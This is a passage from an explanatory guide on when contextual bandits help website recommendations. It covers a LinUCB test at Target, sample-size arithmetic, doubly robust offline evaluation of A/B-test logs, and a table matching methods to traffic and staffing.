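All their data sets were stable over time, unlike a news site's data. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) notes that exploration-free policies have so far had good results only with linear rewards, stable conditions and a huge variety of contexts. A greedy policy therefore looks most useful to a medium-sized organisation with plenty of data about its visitors and no one to tune an exploration method. The museum knows little more than each visitor's device and the time of day, so its contexts vary too little for a greedy policy.

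### A page layout that a bandit improved

Bandits outperform simple rules where traffic is high. In *Designing for the Next Click*, Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026) tested LinUCB at the American retailer Target, on product pages that people reach from search engines and social media. The bandit filled each page's seven rows of recommendations, such as "Users also viewed", by choosing from 18 options and ordering them, while the control group saw a fixed order.

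The bandit scores each of the 18 rows separately and shows the seven highest, so it doesn't have to try all of the roughly 160 million ways to choose and order seven rows. For each row, it learns 24 weights, one for each fact about the product and the visitor, or 432 in total. Its reward is a click on the row.

The test ran for almost two weeks on 30% of the pages' traffic, split evenly between the groups, at a retailer that serves millions of users a day.

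| Change against the fixed order | Web | App |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | +4.9% | +2.4% |
| Items added to basket per visitor | +1.5% | +1.1% |
| Order conversion | +2.8% | +0.23% |
| Share of visitors who bought | +2.2% | +0.2% |

All the differences were statistically significant. The gains were larger on the web, where most visitors had not logged in, so the bandit had to rely mainly on product information, which a small shop also has.

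A small organisation doesn't have Target's traffic. If 5% of visits led to a click, a site would need about 254,000 visits to reliably detect a 4.9% relative improvement. At 500 visits a day, the test would take about 17 months, and the improvement would add just over one click a day. Target also retrains its model daily and runs a separate service for it that answers 95% of requests in under 25 milliseconds.

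The comparison leaves some doubt about how much a bandit was needed, because the fixed order was the same for every type of product. According to Rath and colleagues, the bandit learned to show "Save on similar items" beside products on promotion, and a row of best-selling Apple products to people looking for an Apple Watch. A merchandiser could write both as rules. Testing the bandit against a few such rules would have shown what learning added.

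Other learned systems have also beaten hand-written rules. Hu and colleagues report a live test in which Autodesk replaced its rule-based recommendations with a model that reads each visitor's recent activity. Clicks on the home page's product and industry recommendations rose by 10.3%, and orders by 14.8%. The model has no bandit exploration, so the result supports personalisation more than bandits. The model needs a live stream of user activity and graphics processors that update each user's profile in the background.

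### Using an ordinary A/B test to decide

An operator that has run an A/B test and saved a few facts about each visitor can use the results to estimate whether a contextual bandit would have helped. This is possible because each visitor was shown a version at random, with known probabilities. Rath and colleagues call it infeasible to compare bandits offline, which is true of a log from a fixed order but not of one from an A/B test.

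Suppose a site tested two banners on equal numbers of phone and computer users, with these click rates:

| Visitors | Banner A | Banner B |
|---|---|---|
| On a phone | 6% | 4% |
| On a computer | 4% | 7% |

Context helps only when the best option changes from one group to another. Always showing banner A earns 5%, and always showing banner B earns 5.5%. Showing A on phones and B on computers earns 6.5%, one percentage point more than always showing B. If A instead beat B by 6% to 5% on phones and by 8% to 4% on computers, the gap would be wider on computers, but A would be best on both, so a contextual bandit would do no better than always showing A.

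Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, do this with many facts at once. They split the log in two, fit models of the reward on one part, and estimate on the other part how each candidate policy would have done. Splitting matters because a policy judged on the data that shaped it will look too good. Their main estimate is called doubly robust. For each visitor it is

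predicted reward of the policy's choice + (actual reward − predicted reward) / propensity

where the second term applies only if the visitor actually saw that choice. Suppose the policy would show banner B, the model predicts a 7% click rate, and the test showed each banner half the time. A visitor who saw B and clicked counts as 0.07 + 0.93/0.5 = 1.93. One who saw B and did not click counts as 0.07 − 0.07/0.5 = −0.07, and one who saw A counts as 0.07. The average over many visitors is right even if the model is wrong, as long as the propensities are correct. As in any off-policy evaluation, the estimate is steadier when there are few options.

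Alves and colleagues tested the method on three public data sets. The first covered 64,000 customers who received one of two marketing emails or none. The contextual policies did not clearly beat the best fixed choice there, so the researchers saw no reason to use a bandit. The contextual policies were consistently better on 2.5 million records from the advertising company Criteo. The results were inconclusive for 614 people from a study of job training. In the researchers' own simulations, 3,000 records were enough to reach a conclusion, but the best option's success rate was often several times that of the alternative.

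The method assumes that visitors will respond in future as they did during the test. It estimates how well an already trained policy performs, so it leaves out the clicks lost while a live bandit learns. Alves and colleagues trust it to distinguish contextual policies from fixed ones, but not to rank similar bandits.

Even if the log shows that the best option depends on the visitor, the operator may not need a bandit. In the banner example, the rule "A on phones, B on computers" gives the whole gain. A bandit has an advantage when there are too many groups for such rules, or when the best choice keeps changing.

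### Choosing a method

The thresholds below use the same arithmetic as the museum example. With ten options, a 5% click rate and 10% exploration, a site with 10,000 visits a day shows each option at random at least 100 times a day. It can distinguish an option with a 5% click rate from one with 10% in about five days, and could detect an overall gain like Target's in about 25 days. With 1,000 visits a day, the first comparison takes six weeks and the second more than eight months. If the reward is a purchase that 1% of visitors make, each comparison needs about five times as many visits.

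An operator that believes it owes its suppliers exposure should add a labelled random slot, however much traffic it has and even if it also uses a bandit.

| Visits a day | Number of options | How long options last | Wait for the reward | Staff | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Up to 20 | Any | Any | An editor | Editorial list and a labelled random slot |
| Under 1,000 | Two | A year or more | Up to a day | Someone who can split the traffic | Short fixed test, then the better option for everyone |
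| Any | Hundreds or more | Any | No reward needed | A part-time developer | Similar items, matched by their text |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Up to 20 | Months | Up to a day | A developer | Adjusted popularity list and a labelled random slot |
| Over 10,000 | Hundreds | Days | Minutes | Editors and a developer | Formula that combines popularity, recency and editors' scores |
| Over 10,000 | Up to 20 | Months | A month | An analyst | Fixed test that waits for the outcome |
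| Over 10,000 | Up to 20 | Weeks or more | Up to a day | An engineer and a data scientist | Bandit, if an A/B log shows that the best option differs between visitors and simple rules can't capture it |
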